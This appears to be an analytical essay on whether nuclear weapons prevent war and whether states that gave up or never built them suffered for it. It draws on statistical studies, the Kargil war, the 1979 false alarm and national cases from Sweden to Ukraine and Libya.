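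The studies also count wars, while Thatcher and other critics of one-sided restraint worried at least as much about submission. Diehl's *Armaments without War* (1985) examined confrontations that ended without fighting. After an arms race, one side was more likely to give in and stalemate was less likely. One-sided build-ups, which should be the most useful for blackmail, had no connection with any of these outcomes. This is evidence against the fear of coercion by armed forces in general, but we can infer little from it about a weapon that only one side has.

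Most of the studies measure arms races by military spending, so new weapons are hard to find in these figures. Crescenzi and Diehl recommended relying less on spending as a measure. A country can develop a decisive weapon with a small part of its budget, and a technology that private companies pay for may not appear in the defence budget. When two rivals both decide against a weapon, they may spend the money on tanks and aircraft instead, and the dispute studies would then record an arms race. If they save the money, they look the same in the data as two states that never considered the weapon.

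## Would the world have been more violent without nuclear weapons?

The claim that a weapon's absence itself does harm is strongest for nuclear weapons. If the bomb kept the United States and the Soviet Union from fighting a third world war, they would have fought one even if the laws of physics had made the bomb impossible.

A world without nuclear weapons would also have no nuclear wars. A fair comparison therefore requires estimating both how much the bomb reduced the chance of war between the great powers and how likely a nuclear war is.

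### The case that the bomb kept the peace

The great powers fought two world wars between 1914 and 1945 and have not fought another since. According to Coulson's *Likelihood of Major War*, the historian John Lewis Gaddis coined the term "long peace" for this in 1986.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known explanation in a 1981 paper, which argued that the spread of nuclear weapons might be a good thing. In his view, conventional wars start because leaders can persuade themselves that they will win without losing too much. Nuclear weapons make that very hard to believe, because an attacker has to expect at least a few surviving warheads to hit its cities, and no gain would be worth that. In the bargaining model, the greater damage expected from war widens the range of settlements that both sides would prefer to fighting.

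Gaddis also thought nuclear weapons had discouraged escalation, but he gave several other reasons for the peace. There were only two superpowers, they lived far apart and traded little, and each largely left the other's sphere of influence alone. Spy satellites made a surprise attack less likely. His explanation therefore leaves open how much of the peace would have survived without the bomb.

The Cuban Missile Crisis can support either side. Kennedy and Khrushchev both made concessions because they feared a nuclear war, as Waltz would predict. But the crisis was itself about nuclear missiles.

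### Other reasons for the peace

The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that nuclear weapons were essentially irrelevant to the long peace after the Second World War. In his view, that war had already shown how terrible another great war would be, and both superpowers had done well out of it and wanted to keep what they had. He also argued that Soviet leaders put their hopes in revolutions abroad rather than in invading Western Europe, and that they knew American factories could outproduce theirs in a long war. Mueller compared nuclear war to jumping from a fiftieth-floor window and a great conventional war to jumping from a fifth-floor one. The higher jump is more certain to kill, but hardly anyone who values life would choose either.

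People who credit the bomb with keeping the peace reply that the First World War was also terrible, and Europe was at war again 21 years later. Mueller answers that the first war turned almost everyone in Europe against fighting, and that it took Hitler to start the second. This is plausible, but it means that one determined leader can start a war even when almost everyone else dreads it. The bomb might deter such a leader even if the memory of past wars does not.

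Robert Jervis, another political scientist, objected to Mueller's argument on the grounds that the speed and certainty of nuclear destruction matter. An aggressor can hope to win a conventional war quickly, as Germany did when it beat France in six weeks in 1940. Some leaders have started conventional wars and escaped serious harm, but no leader could reasonably expect that in a war against a country with a large nuclear arsenal.

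Historians can't easily separate these explanations because the bomb, the memory of the war, the two superpowers and the American alliances all emerged within a few years of each other. Jervis himself thought the bomb's impact on world politics was "hard to discern", as quoted by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security.

### Comparing pairs of states

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, analysed a large dataset of pairs of countries. Each observation was one pair in one year, such as the United States and the Soviet Union in 1962, and he controlled for factors such as distance and alliances. When only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons, militarised disputes and wars were more likely. When both had them, the odds of war were sharply lower.

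The earlier estimate was that pairs of nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the effect of nuclear weapons on conflict*, reanalysed the data and found that these pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs. Bell and Miller (2013) attributed the earlier figure to a computational error.

The difficulty is visible in the raw counts from Rauchhaus's data, which Beiser-McGrath (2020), in *Separation and Rare Events*, sets out.

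| Pairs of states | Observations | Wars | Share with a war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both nuclear | 805 | 0 | 0% |
| All other pairs | 454,814 | 62 | 0.014% |

Models of this kind measure an effect by comparing the odds of war in two groups. If one group has no wars, the best-fitting estimate is infinitely large, a problem statisticians call separation. The computer tries ever larger numbers until it reaches a stopping rule, so the figure it reports depends more on the software than on history.

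Bell and Miller kept the estimate finite with a standard remedy called Firth's method. In the simplest case, it amounts to adding half an observation to each of four combinations: nuclear pairs at war, nuclear pairs at peace, other pairs at war and other pairs at peace. The nuclear pairs then have half a war in 806 observations, and the others have 62.5 wars in 454,815.

But this remedy can distort the result too. Counting half a war in 806 observations gives the nuclear pairs a rate of 0.062 per cent, about four and a half times the rate for the other pairs. Beiser-McGrath, who puts the ratio at six after rounding, points out that this makes the nuclear pairs look more warlike than the others even though they fought no wars. Bell and Miller's full model, which includes other variables, gives a less extreme result. Rainey (2016), in *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models*,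 also warns that the remedy often makes effects look too small and estimates too precise.

Bell and Miller's result therefore doesn't rule out a deterrent effect, because the data couldn't show one even if it existed. If nuclear pairs fought at the same rate as other pairs, 805 observations would produce about 0.11 wars on average, and there would be a 90 per cent chance of seeing none.

But most of the other pairs are poor comparisons, because they are countries like Bolivia and Nepal, which have nothing to fight about and no way of reaching each other. If the nuclear pairs would have fought in 1 per cent of years without the bomb, we would expect about eight wars, and the chance of seeing none would be roughly one in three thousand. On that assumption, the bomb looks very effective at preventing war.

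Nobody knows which rate is right. The Cold War rivals were much more hostile than an average pair of states, which favours a high rate. Bell and Miller give reasons for a lower one: most nuclear states are far apart, and war between great powers is very destructive even with conventional weapons. Some of the pairs, such as the United States and Britain, are also close allies.

The evidence on pairs of states in which only one has nuclear weapons is also disputed. Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict in these pairs but not more wars. They think states that have newly acquired nuclear weapons take on wider interests and so quarrel with countries they had not fought before. Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, reanalysed their work and found that the emboldening effect depended heavily on their choice of cases and method, while a deterrent effect was more robust. Beardsley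 and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, studied international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that opponents of nuclear states were less inclined to turn to violence, but that nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred.

Nuclear rivals may also fight through proxies. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, find that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to engage in indirect conflict. The wars in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan killed millions while the superpowers avoided open war with each other. If the bomb shifted their rivalry into such wars, counting only direct wars makes the nuclear age look more peaceful than it was. But without the bomb, the superpowers might still have backed opposite sides in these wars, and perhaps fought each other as well.

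### How long must the peace last?

The long peace might also be due to luck. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested this in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), using a list of 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003. Each caused at least 1,000 battle deaths, and the Second World War caused 16.6 million.

The sizes of the larger wars roughly follow a power law. Clauset estimates that, among wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, the chance that a war kills more than *x* soldiers is proportional to *x* to the power of −0.53. Wars at least ten times as deadly are therefore only about 3.4 times as rare. With such a distribution, a few giant wars cause most of the deaths, and long periods without one are normal.

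*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) simulates alternative histories in which the world never becomes more peaceful. Each simulated war begins in the same year as a real one, but its death toll is drawn at random from those of all the real wars. The paper defines a large war as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths, which a quarter of the wars reached. In reality, there were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939 and 5 from 1940 to 2003. In 62 per cent of the simulated histories, there was a period at least as long and as quiet as the one after 1940.

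This test makes luck look quite likely because the quiet period could fall anywhere in the 181 years. For the 64 years from 1940 in particular, the long-run average predicts eight or nine large wars, and a rough calculation puts the chance of five or fewer at about 15 per cent. That is much lower than 62 per cent, but still above the 5 per cent threshold below which researchers usually rule out chance.

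Clauset estimates that the post-war pattern would have to continue for another 100 to 140 years to pass that threshold. Even if there were no large wars after 2003, passing it would take only a few decades less.

Clauset told Pacific Standard, in *War May Be Closer Than We Think*, that nuclear weapons had "evidently not changed" how often wars start or how large they are. His test can't support such a firm statement. He accepts elsewhere that he can rule out only a dramatic change, and one that would take another century to detect may still have happened. He also counts wars anywhere in the world, while Gaddis was writing about the great powers. Clauset acknowledges that more wars in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia could have hidden a fall in the risk of war between nuclear states.

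Cunen (2020) reached a different answer by modelling the whole range of war death tolls instead of only the largest. The paper found signs that wars became less deadly from about 1950. Even if that change was real, nuclear weapons, American alliances or the memory of the Second World War could explain it equally well.

### Kargil, 1999

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Within a year, Pakistani troops had crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between the two countries, and occupied mountain posts near the town of Kargil that Indian soldiers had left for the winter. India discovered them in May 1999 and spent about two months driving them out with infantry, artillery and aircraft. India reported 527 of its soldiers killed. Estimates of Pakistan's losses range from several hundred to several thousand. In July, Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew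 to Washington and agreed to withdraw.

War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* lists the Sino-Soviet border conflict of 1969 and Kargil as the two conflicts in which the forces of nuclear-armed states fought each other. The list does not include the air strikes that India and Pakistan exchanged in 2019 and 2025. States without nuclear weapons have also attacked nuclear powers. Egypt and Syria went to war with Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falklands from Britain in 1982.

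Gerchicoff (2013) argues in *Restraining Kargil* that the 1999 Kargil war between India and Pakistan is evidence for deterrence, because fear of nuclear war best explains why the conflict stayed small. India ordered its pilots not to cross the Line of Control, although this made their attacks harder. In 1965, before either country had nuclear weapons, India had responded to a Pakistani operation in Kashmir by invading Pakistan itself. But India had another reason for restraint in 1999, since it was winning both the battle and the support of foreign governments.

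Nuclear weapons may even have helped cause the fighting. Kapur (2008) argues that they encouraged Pakistan to take the risk by protecting it from all-out retaliation. Scholars call this the stability–instability paradox. If both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, they can fight smaller wars more safely. In *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, Trager (2024) finds the same pattern in a formal model, in which conventional war becomes much less likely when either side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. But Bell and Miller found little evidence that pairs of nuclear states fight more at low levels once they allowed for each pair's earlier history. Pakistan had sent fighters into Kashmir in 1947 and 1965, before it had the bomb, so it may not have needed the bomb to do so again.

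India and Pakistan had militarised crises in 2001–02, 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025, none of which became a full-scale war. *Escalation dynamics under the nuclear shadow* attributes this partly to nuclear deterrence. But the two countries also avoided full-scale war between 1971 and 1998, and either could have feared the other's nuclear weapons for only part of that time.

Kargil also shows how much the statistics depend on the classification of a single conflict. Rauchhaus's data include no wars between nuclear-armed states because they leave Kargil out. If researchers count it as a war, the nuclear pairs have one war in 805 observations, or 0.12 per cent, which is about nine times the rate for all other pairs.

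### The false alarm of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado, the Pentagon and the American bomber command showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers alerted nuclear missile crews, and fighter aircraft took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not on board. Officers checked data from the satellites and radars that would have detected real missiles and found no sign of an attack. The alarm lasted about six minutes. Data for a training exercise had somehow got into the live warning system.

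The political scientist Scott Sagan, Waltz's main opponent in this debate, studied such incidents in American records. He argues that armed forces are large organisations with their own routines and interests, so they don't behave like the single careful decision-maker in Waltz's theory. Safety measures can also cause accidents in a complicated system. The exercise data behind the 1979 false alarm was meant to train people to recognise an attack. The Air Force responded by moving its testing to a separate site, but seven months later a faulty computer chip set off new false alarms.

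Waltz replied that the record supports his side, because none of the many alarms and accidents over several decades has led to a nuclear war. Leaders know the consequences of a mistake, so they wait for confirmation. In 1979 the officers checked, and nobody came close to ordering a launch.

A false alarm is more dangerous during a crisis, because officers who expect a war have more reason to believe it. The 1979 alarm came at a fairly calm time, when a sudden Soviet attack made little sense. Sagan found a similar error on 28 October 1962, at the end of the Cuban Missile Crisis. Radar operators in New Jersey, confused by a test tape, reported a missile from Cuba heading for Florida. Their commanders waited, and learned that the report was false when nothing exploded. If physics had ruled out the bomb, a false alarm of this kind could at worst have started a conventional war, and governments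 would have had much longer to notice the mistake.

### Expected deaths

We can compare the two dangers by multiplying each war's yearly chance by its death toll, as in the earlier calculation from Quillette's estimates. The following numbers are invented.

Suppose that without nuclear weapons there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a great-power war that kills 50 million people. The expected toll is 500,000 deaths a year. Now suppose that with nuclear weapons the yearly chance falls to 0.2 per cent, but the war kills a billion people. The expected toll is then 2 million deaths a year, four times as high, even though war is five times less likely.

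Changing one number at a time can reverse the result.

| Assumptions (all invented) | Expected deaths a year without the bomb | Expected deaths a year with the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 500,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Chance of nuclear war is 0.02%, not 0.2% | 500,000 | 200,000 |
| Nuclear war kills 100 million, not a billion | 500,000 | 200,000 |
| Chance of war without the bomb is 5%, not 1% | 2,500,000 | 2,000,000 |

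With the other numbers fixed, the two worlds are equally deadly when the yearly chance of nuclear war is 0.05 per cent, or one war in 2,000 years on average. The historical record can't show whether the actual risk is above or below that. Two rival states have had nuclear weapons since 1949. The chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war would have been about 96 per cent at a constant yearly risk of 0.05 per cent, 86 per cent at 0.2 per cent, and 46 per cent at 1 per cent.

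The risk in a world without the bomb is just as uncertain. Clauset's model implies a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War about once every 161 years, or a 0.6 per cent chance each year, but it does not factor in who has nuclear weapons. If the risk without the bomb were 1 per cent a year, there would still have been a 44 per cent chance of no such war between 1945 and 2026.

Expert estimates of the risk of nuclear war also vary too widely to settle the question. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons safety and security* puts the yearly chance of nuclear war at 0.01 to 2 per cent and the death toll at tens of millions at least, and possibly billions. If such a war killed a billion people, the expected deaths would be 100,000 a year at the low end and 20 million at the high end. Compared with 500,000 deaths a year without the bomb, nuclear weapons would save many lives at the low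 end and cause millions more deaths at the high end.

Expected deaths also include deaths in wars that may never happen. No nuclear war has occurred since 1945, so if the bomb prevented even one world war, the years since have probably been less violent because of it. But the risk continues, and at 0.2 per cent a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war in the next century is 18 per cent. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would cause as many deaths as twenty wars that killed 50 million each.

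## What happened to states that gave up nuclear weapons or never built them?

Most countries have never had nuclear weapons, and a few have given them up. If one-sided restraint invites attack or blackmail, some of these countries should have suffered one or the other.

### The forecast and the count

In March 1963 four countries had nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. At a news conference that month, a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still had any hope of a treaty banning nuclear tests. He answered that without one there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He thought a president in the 1970s might face a world in which as many as 25 countries had nuclear weapons.

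By 1975 there were probably seven nuclear-armed states, since China, Israel and India had joined the first four. Pakistan and North Korea followed, bringing the total to nine today. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, estimates in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that the nine had 12,187 warheads in total in January 2026.

Kennedy was describing what might happen if the test ban talks failed, so the low number doesn't prove him wrong. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on a partial ban a few months later, and fear of nuclear weapons spreading rapidly encouraged governments to try to prevent it.

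Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that have at least explored a nuclear weapons programme since the late 1930s. Seventeen of them launched one (another published summary of the paper says sixteen), and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. South Africa later gave its weapons up, so 22 of the 31 do not have nuclear weapons now. Governments hide this kind of work, so there may have been others.

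### What the treaty asks, and what else held states back

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main agreement against the spread of the bomb, came into force in 1970. It has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear plants. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty recognises only the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear powers, and those five commit to pursuing disarmament. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

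The treaty has no court or penalties of its own, and it was weak at first. An essay on the history website Bunk calls it "more signal than barrier" in its early years. France, China, Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa all stayed out at first. Inspectors normally visited only the sites a government had declared, which allowed Iraq to run a secret programme alongside them. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that experts later concluded that in 1991 Iraq might have been less than a year from its first test. The IAEA then started checking for hidden sites too, and by 2021 some 133 countries had accepted a protocol that gives its inspectors wider access.

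Governments had other reasons to hold back. American allies could rely on American nuclear weapons, and the United States could threaten to withdraw that protection if they built their own. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor, Canada and the United States threatened to withhold nuclear technology and materials from countries that had not ratified the treaty. A bomb programme also took money from the rest of the armed forces, and sometimes the governing party opposed it. *Reassessing why states build or forgo nuclear weapons* (2021) compares Pakistan and France, which have the bomb, with Egypt and South Africa, which ended up without it. It concludes that none of the usual explanations is enough on its own.

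### Sweden

Sweden was neutral, had its own uranium and lay close to the Soviet Union. Its defence researchers began studying the bomb soon after Hiroshima, and in 1954 the supreme commander, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for Sweden to get one. Sweden planned to use its uranium in reactors that would produce both electricity and plutonium.

Sweden's governing Social Democrats disagreed among themselves, and the party's women's federation campaigned against the bomb. The government put off the decision but allowed research on protection against nuclear attack, defined so loosely that it covered much of what a bomb designer would need to know. By the mid-1960s many officers had lost interest because a bomb would have taken money they wanted for aircraft and other conventional forces. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968 and ended the remaining work in the early 1970s.

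The Soviet Union never attacked Sweden. The most alarming incident came in October 1981, when a Soviet submarine ran aground near a Swedish naval base, and the Swedish government concluded that it was almost certainly carrying nuclear weapons. Even without nuclear weapons of its own, Sweden kept a large air force and a conscript army, and it secretly prepared to receive help from NATO countries in a war. Its history suggests that a state can safely do without nuclear weapons if it has other means of defence, but not that restraint is safe in general.

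### South Africa

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. In the late 1970s its white minority government was fighting in Angola, where Cuba had sent troops, and was increasingly isolated. By 1989 it had six finished bombs that aircraft could carry. If Soviet-backed forces threatened the country, the government planned to reveal the bombs, perhaps with a test. It meant this to frighten the Western powers into helping, and never planned to win a war with the bombs.

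That danger faded after December 1988, when Cuba agreed to withdraw from Angola. F. W. de Klerk became president the following year and ordered the bombs dismantled. He wanted to end the country's isolation, and critics suspect he also didn't want a future black majority government to inherit the bombs. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, which helped persuade other African countries to join, and de Klerk told parliament about the bombs in March 1993.

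South Africa is a clear example of the selection effect. Nobody attacked it after it disarmed, but the government disarmed because it already felt safe, as the Cubans were leaving and none of its neighbours was strong enough to invade.

### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil were old rivals, and in the 1970s both had military governments with ambitious nuclear plans. Each secretly learned to enrich uranium, a process that can produce either reactor fuel or the material for a bomb. Argentina announced its success in 1983 and Brazil in 1987. Neither built a weapon, and historians still disagree about whether Argentina's leaders wanted one. Brazil's air force dug a deep shaft at Cachimbo, in the Amazon region, that looked suitable for a nuclear test.

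Argentina and Brazil began cooperating on nuclear energy in 1980, before either returned to civilian rule. In 1987 President Alfonsín of Argentina showed his Brazilian counterpart, José Sarney, around the formerly secret enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, and Sarney returned the invitation the next year. In 1990 President Collor of Brazil symbolically closed the Cachimbo shaft. In 1991 the two governments set up a joint agency through which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

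The agreement between Argentina and Brazil is the best example of agreed restraint among the national cases. Each state could have built weapons in secret, but each let its rival inspect its most sensitive plants, and neither has broken the agreement in more than thirty years. The agreement was easier to keep than one between the Cold War superpowers would have been, because the two countries had not fought each other since 1852 and neither threatened the other's survival. Their restraint has lasted even though both still know how to enrich uranium and could still build weapons.

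### South Korea and Taiwan

In 1971 the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops from South Korea. President Park Chung-hee feared that the rest would follow and started a secret nuclear weapons programme. He arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger the alliance and the financing of South Korea's nuclear power stations. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975 and dropped the French plant early in 1976, though some secret work seems to have continued until about the time of Park's assassination in 1979.

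North Korea has not invaded again, but it has made smaller attacks. South Korea blames it for sinking a warship in March 2010, which killed 46 sailors. That November, North Korea shelled a South Korean island and killed four people. South Korean nuclear weapons might not have prevented these incidents, since Pakistan's troops entered Kargil even though India had nuclear weapons.

Taiwan began its programme after China's first nuclear test in 1964. It bought a research reactor from Canada and worked on extracting plutonium until American pressure forced it to stop in the late 1970s. It quietly resumed the work. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, fled to the United States, which then made Taiwan shut the reactor down. China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan in 1995 and 1996, and the United States sent two aircraft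 carrier groups to the area. China has not invaded, but it still claims the island and has not ruled out force.

South Korea and Taiwan gave up trying to build nuclear weapons while under the protection of the United States, which had thousands. Their safety is therefore weak evidence against nuclear deterrence. It does show that a threatened state can have an alternative to building its own bomb, as long as it trusts its protector. Taiwan has less reason for trust than South Korea, because the United States ended their defence treaty in 1980.

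### Did the treaty hold anyone back?

Sweden lost interest in the bomb before the NPT existed. South Africa joined the treaty after taking its bombs apart, and Argentina and Brazil joined after opening their nuclear plants to each other. In all four cases, the treaty confirmed a decision the government had already made. South Korea, by contrast, joined under American pressure while its weapons programme was still going.

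Sceptics think most members resemble the first four. They think the treaty attracts states that don't want the bomb anyway and has little effect on the rest. Supporters reply that inspections make cheating harder to hide, so other states can respond to it with sanctions or threats. According to CSIS, no country has produced a nuclear weapon while under the treaty's inspections.

Statistical studies disagree about whether joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) makes countries less likely to seek nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes 13 studies that compared membership with weapons programmes. Six found that members were less likely to seek weapons, and seven found mixed results or no clear link. Even a strong link would not prove much, because countries choose whether to join. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation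 Regime* notes that scholars have mostly judged the treaty by the absence of new nuclear states, but this measure also credits the treaty for countries that never wanted a bomb.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address the problem in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then matched members with non-members that were similar on that estimate and on other measures. The estimated chance that a country was pursuing a bomb in a given year was 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it.

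This is the best statistical evidence that the treaty restrains states, but matching can account only for differences that researchers can measure. A government that secretly wants a bomb will try to look like one that doesn't. If such governments tended to stay out of the treaty, the comparison would exaggerate the treaty's effect. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their finding, and CSIS considers the result strong but not conclusive.

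A treaty that mostly confirms decisions states have already made can still make those decisions last. *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) argues that members who see years with few violations become more likely to comply, and those who see widespread cheating become more likely to cheat. It supports this with statistics on members' weapons programmes and with the history of Japan, which has considered building a bomb several times. It also uses Australia and Switzerland to illustrate that states, like players in a stag hunt, are reluctant to join without some assurance that others will comply.

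### Ukraine

People who think restraint invites attack now cite Ukraine more than any other country. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian territory, along with thousands of shorter-range ones. Together they made up the third-largest arsenal in the world. The shorter-range weapons had all gone to Russia by May 1992.

Ukraine had physical custody of the remaining missiles and bombers, but Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukraine therefore couldn't order a launch, though it could probably have prevented one from its territory. It might have gained control with time, since it had skilled engineers and a factory that had built some of the missiles. Estimates of how long this would have taken range from several months to well over a year. Keeping the arsenal working would have been harder, because warheads age and Ukraine had no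 plants to enrich uranium or produce plutonium for new ones.

In a debate between two American scholars in Foreign Affairs in the summer of 1993, John Mearsheimer argued that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent. He wrote that Russia had often dominated Ukraine and that the two had disputes that could lead to war, including over Crimea and Ukraine's large Russian minority. In his view, conventional forces could not defend Ukraine against a nuclear power, and he did not expect any state, including the United States, to give it a meaningful security guarantee. He also predicted that Ukraine would keep the weapons whatever the West did.

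Steven Miller replied that trying to keep its nuclear weapons would make Ukraine less safe. He argued that the attempt would turn Russia into a committed enemy and lose Ukraine the Western support it needed. Russia might attack to prevent the shift in power before Ukraine had a nuclear force it could control. Even if Ukraine acquired such a force, a small arsenal with poor warning systems could tempt both sides to fire first in a crisis.

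Ukraine's leaders chose to give up the weapons. Under a January 1994 deal with Russia and the United States, the country received fuel for its nuclear power stations and money to dismantle the missiles. On 5 December 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum with Ukraine. They promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, not to attack it or put economic pressure on it, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. They promised to seek help from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, only if Ukraine faced aggression involving nuclear weapons. They did not promise to fight for Ukraine. The last warhead left the country in 1996.

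In 2014, after protesters drove out Ukraine's pro-Russian president, Russia seized Crimea and backed an armed revolt in the east. President Putin suggested that the upheaval had created a new state to which Russia had promised nothing. In February 2022 Russia invaded the whole country, and the war has since killed or wounded hundreds of thousands of soldiers and civilians.

Mearsheimer was wrong about what Ukraine would do, but right about Russia and about how little a written promise would protect Ukraine. Bill Clinton said in 2023 that he felt a personal stake in the war because he had pressed Ukraine to disarm. Russia's nuclear arsenal has also helped it, since fear of nuclear war is one reason NATO countries have sent Ukraine weapons but not troops to fight.

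To show that Ukraine made a mistake, however, we would need to know how dangerous it would have been to keep the weapons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disarmed Ukraine faced a 40 per cent chance of a major Russian invasion over the next thirty years, and that a working arsenal would have reduced this to 10 per cent. Let *t* be the chance that Russia would have attacked while Ukraine was trying to gain control of the warheads. The probability of war if Ukraine kept them is then *t* + (1 − *t*) × 0.1, which is below 40 per cent as long as *t* is less than one-third.

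People who think Ukraine should have kept the weapons can argue that *t* was small, since the Russian army of the mid-1990s couldn't even subdue Chechnya quickly. Those who disagree can reply that a weak army might have made Moscow rely on its own nuclear weapons, and that the calculation treats all wars as equal when one with Ukrainian warheads might have destroyed both countries' cities. Nuclear weapons also might not have deterred every kind of attack. Soldiers without insignia took over Crimea in 2014 almost without firing, and a threat to destroy Moscow in response would have been hard to believe. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops occupied part of Russia's Kursk region despite Russia's enormous nuclear arsenal.

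Kazakhstan and Belarus also inherited Soviet warheads, gave them up and received similar promises in Budapest. Russia has invaded neither. Belarus became its close ally, and SIPRI notes that the Russian and Belarusian governments now say Russian nuclear weapons are back in Belarus. So giving up the weapons wasn't enough by itself to cause the invasion of Ukraine. Russia wanted to control Ukraine's politics and territory, and Ukraine had no deterrent of its own and no ally committed to defending it.

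### Libya

Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler from 1969, spent decades trying to get a nuclear bomb. In the late 1990s he began buying centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, who also supplied a weapon design. But Libya had few people who could use the equipment. By 2003 it had set up only small groups of centrifuges, many parts were still in boxes, and it had produced no material for a bomb.

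Gaddafi wanted to escape sanctions and opened secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003, the month they invaded Iraq. In October the authorities seized a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. On 19 December he announced that he was giving up Libya's nuclear weapons programme. American and British experts removed the equipment. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

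In February 2011 Libyans rose against Muammar Gaddafi. His forces advanced on the rebel city of Benghazi, and on 17 March the UN Security Council authorised military action to protect civilians. NATO aircraft then bombed his forces for seven months, and rebels killed him on 20 October. In March, North Korea's foreign ministry had declared that the 2003 deal, in which Libya agreed to give up its nuclear weapons programme, was a trick to disarm the country before invading it.

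A Libyan bomb might well have kept NATO away, because the Western governments were not defending themselves and few would have risked losing a city to help the rebels. But Gaddafi had only a badly run programme to give up. He would have needed to build a bomb within eight years, under sanctions, after foreign intelligence services had penetrated his supply network. Continuing also risked an attack, and that risk must have looked serious in 2003, with American troops in Baghdad. And a bomb would not have stopped the uprising, because a ruler cannot sensibly use one on his own cities.

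Libya's case did more damage to later disarmament talks than to the general argument that states can be safe without nuclear weapons. Western leaders had presented Libya as proof that a government could disarm and be welcomed back. Any ruler who depends on force at home now has to ask whether the countries that welcome him back would later help overthrow him. This is a commitment problem, because nothing would hold those countries to a promise to leave him alone once a revolt began.

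### North Korea

North Korea, by contrast, built nuclear weapons. It joined the NPT in 1985, froze its plutonium production under a deal with the United States in 1994, and left the treaty in 2003 after the deal collapsed. It tested its first bomb in 2006, and SIPRI estimates that it now has about 60 warheads.

No foreign power has invaded North Korea or overthrown its rulers since its first nuclear test in 2006, and its leaders often contrast this with what happened to Libya and Iraq. But nobody invaded it between 1953 and 2006 either. It had a defence treaty with China and thousands of artillery pieces, many within range of Seoul, so an attack would have led to heavy losses even before it had the bomb. Its nuclear programme brought it closer to war in 1994, when the United States considered bombing its reactor. The bomb has also led to sanctions that have badly hurt its economy.

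North Korea is evidence that agreements can fail. It cheated while it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, left when it suited its plans and kept what it had gained. Other governments knew what it was doing and had more than three years between its withdrawal and its first nuclear test, but they did not stop it. But this breakout did not cause the rush to rearm that Schelling expected in a disarmed world. South Korea and Japan, the neighbours it threatened most, stayed in the treaty and under American protection.

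### Was a usable weapon within reach?

The table compares how close each country was to a weapon it could fire with the risks it would have run by carrying on.

| Country | How close to a usable weapon | Main risks of carrying on |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Designs and reactors, but no bomb | Weaker conventional forces; becoming a Soviet nuclear target |
| South Africa | Six finished bombs | Longer isolation; uncertain control during a change of regime |
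| Argentina and Brazil | Enrichment plants, but no bomb | An arms race with each other; loss of foreign technology |
| South Korea | Years away | Loss of the American alliance |
| Taiwan | Probably a year or more away | Loss of American support; a Chinese attack |
| Ukraine | Finished warheads it could not launch | A Russian attack; loss of Western aid |
| Libya | Years away | Sanctions; an American attack |

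South Africa was the only state to give up nuclear weapons it could have used, and nobody attacked it. Ukraine and Libya were attacked, but neither had given up a weapon it could fire. Their cases are therefore better evidence that a state with a powerful enemy and no reliable ally may regret not having tried to obtain a deterrent. They don't quite support the usual lesson, that a state should never surrender its deterrent.

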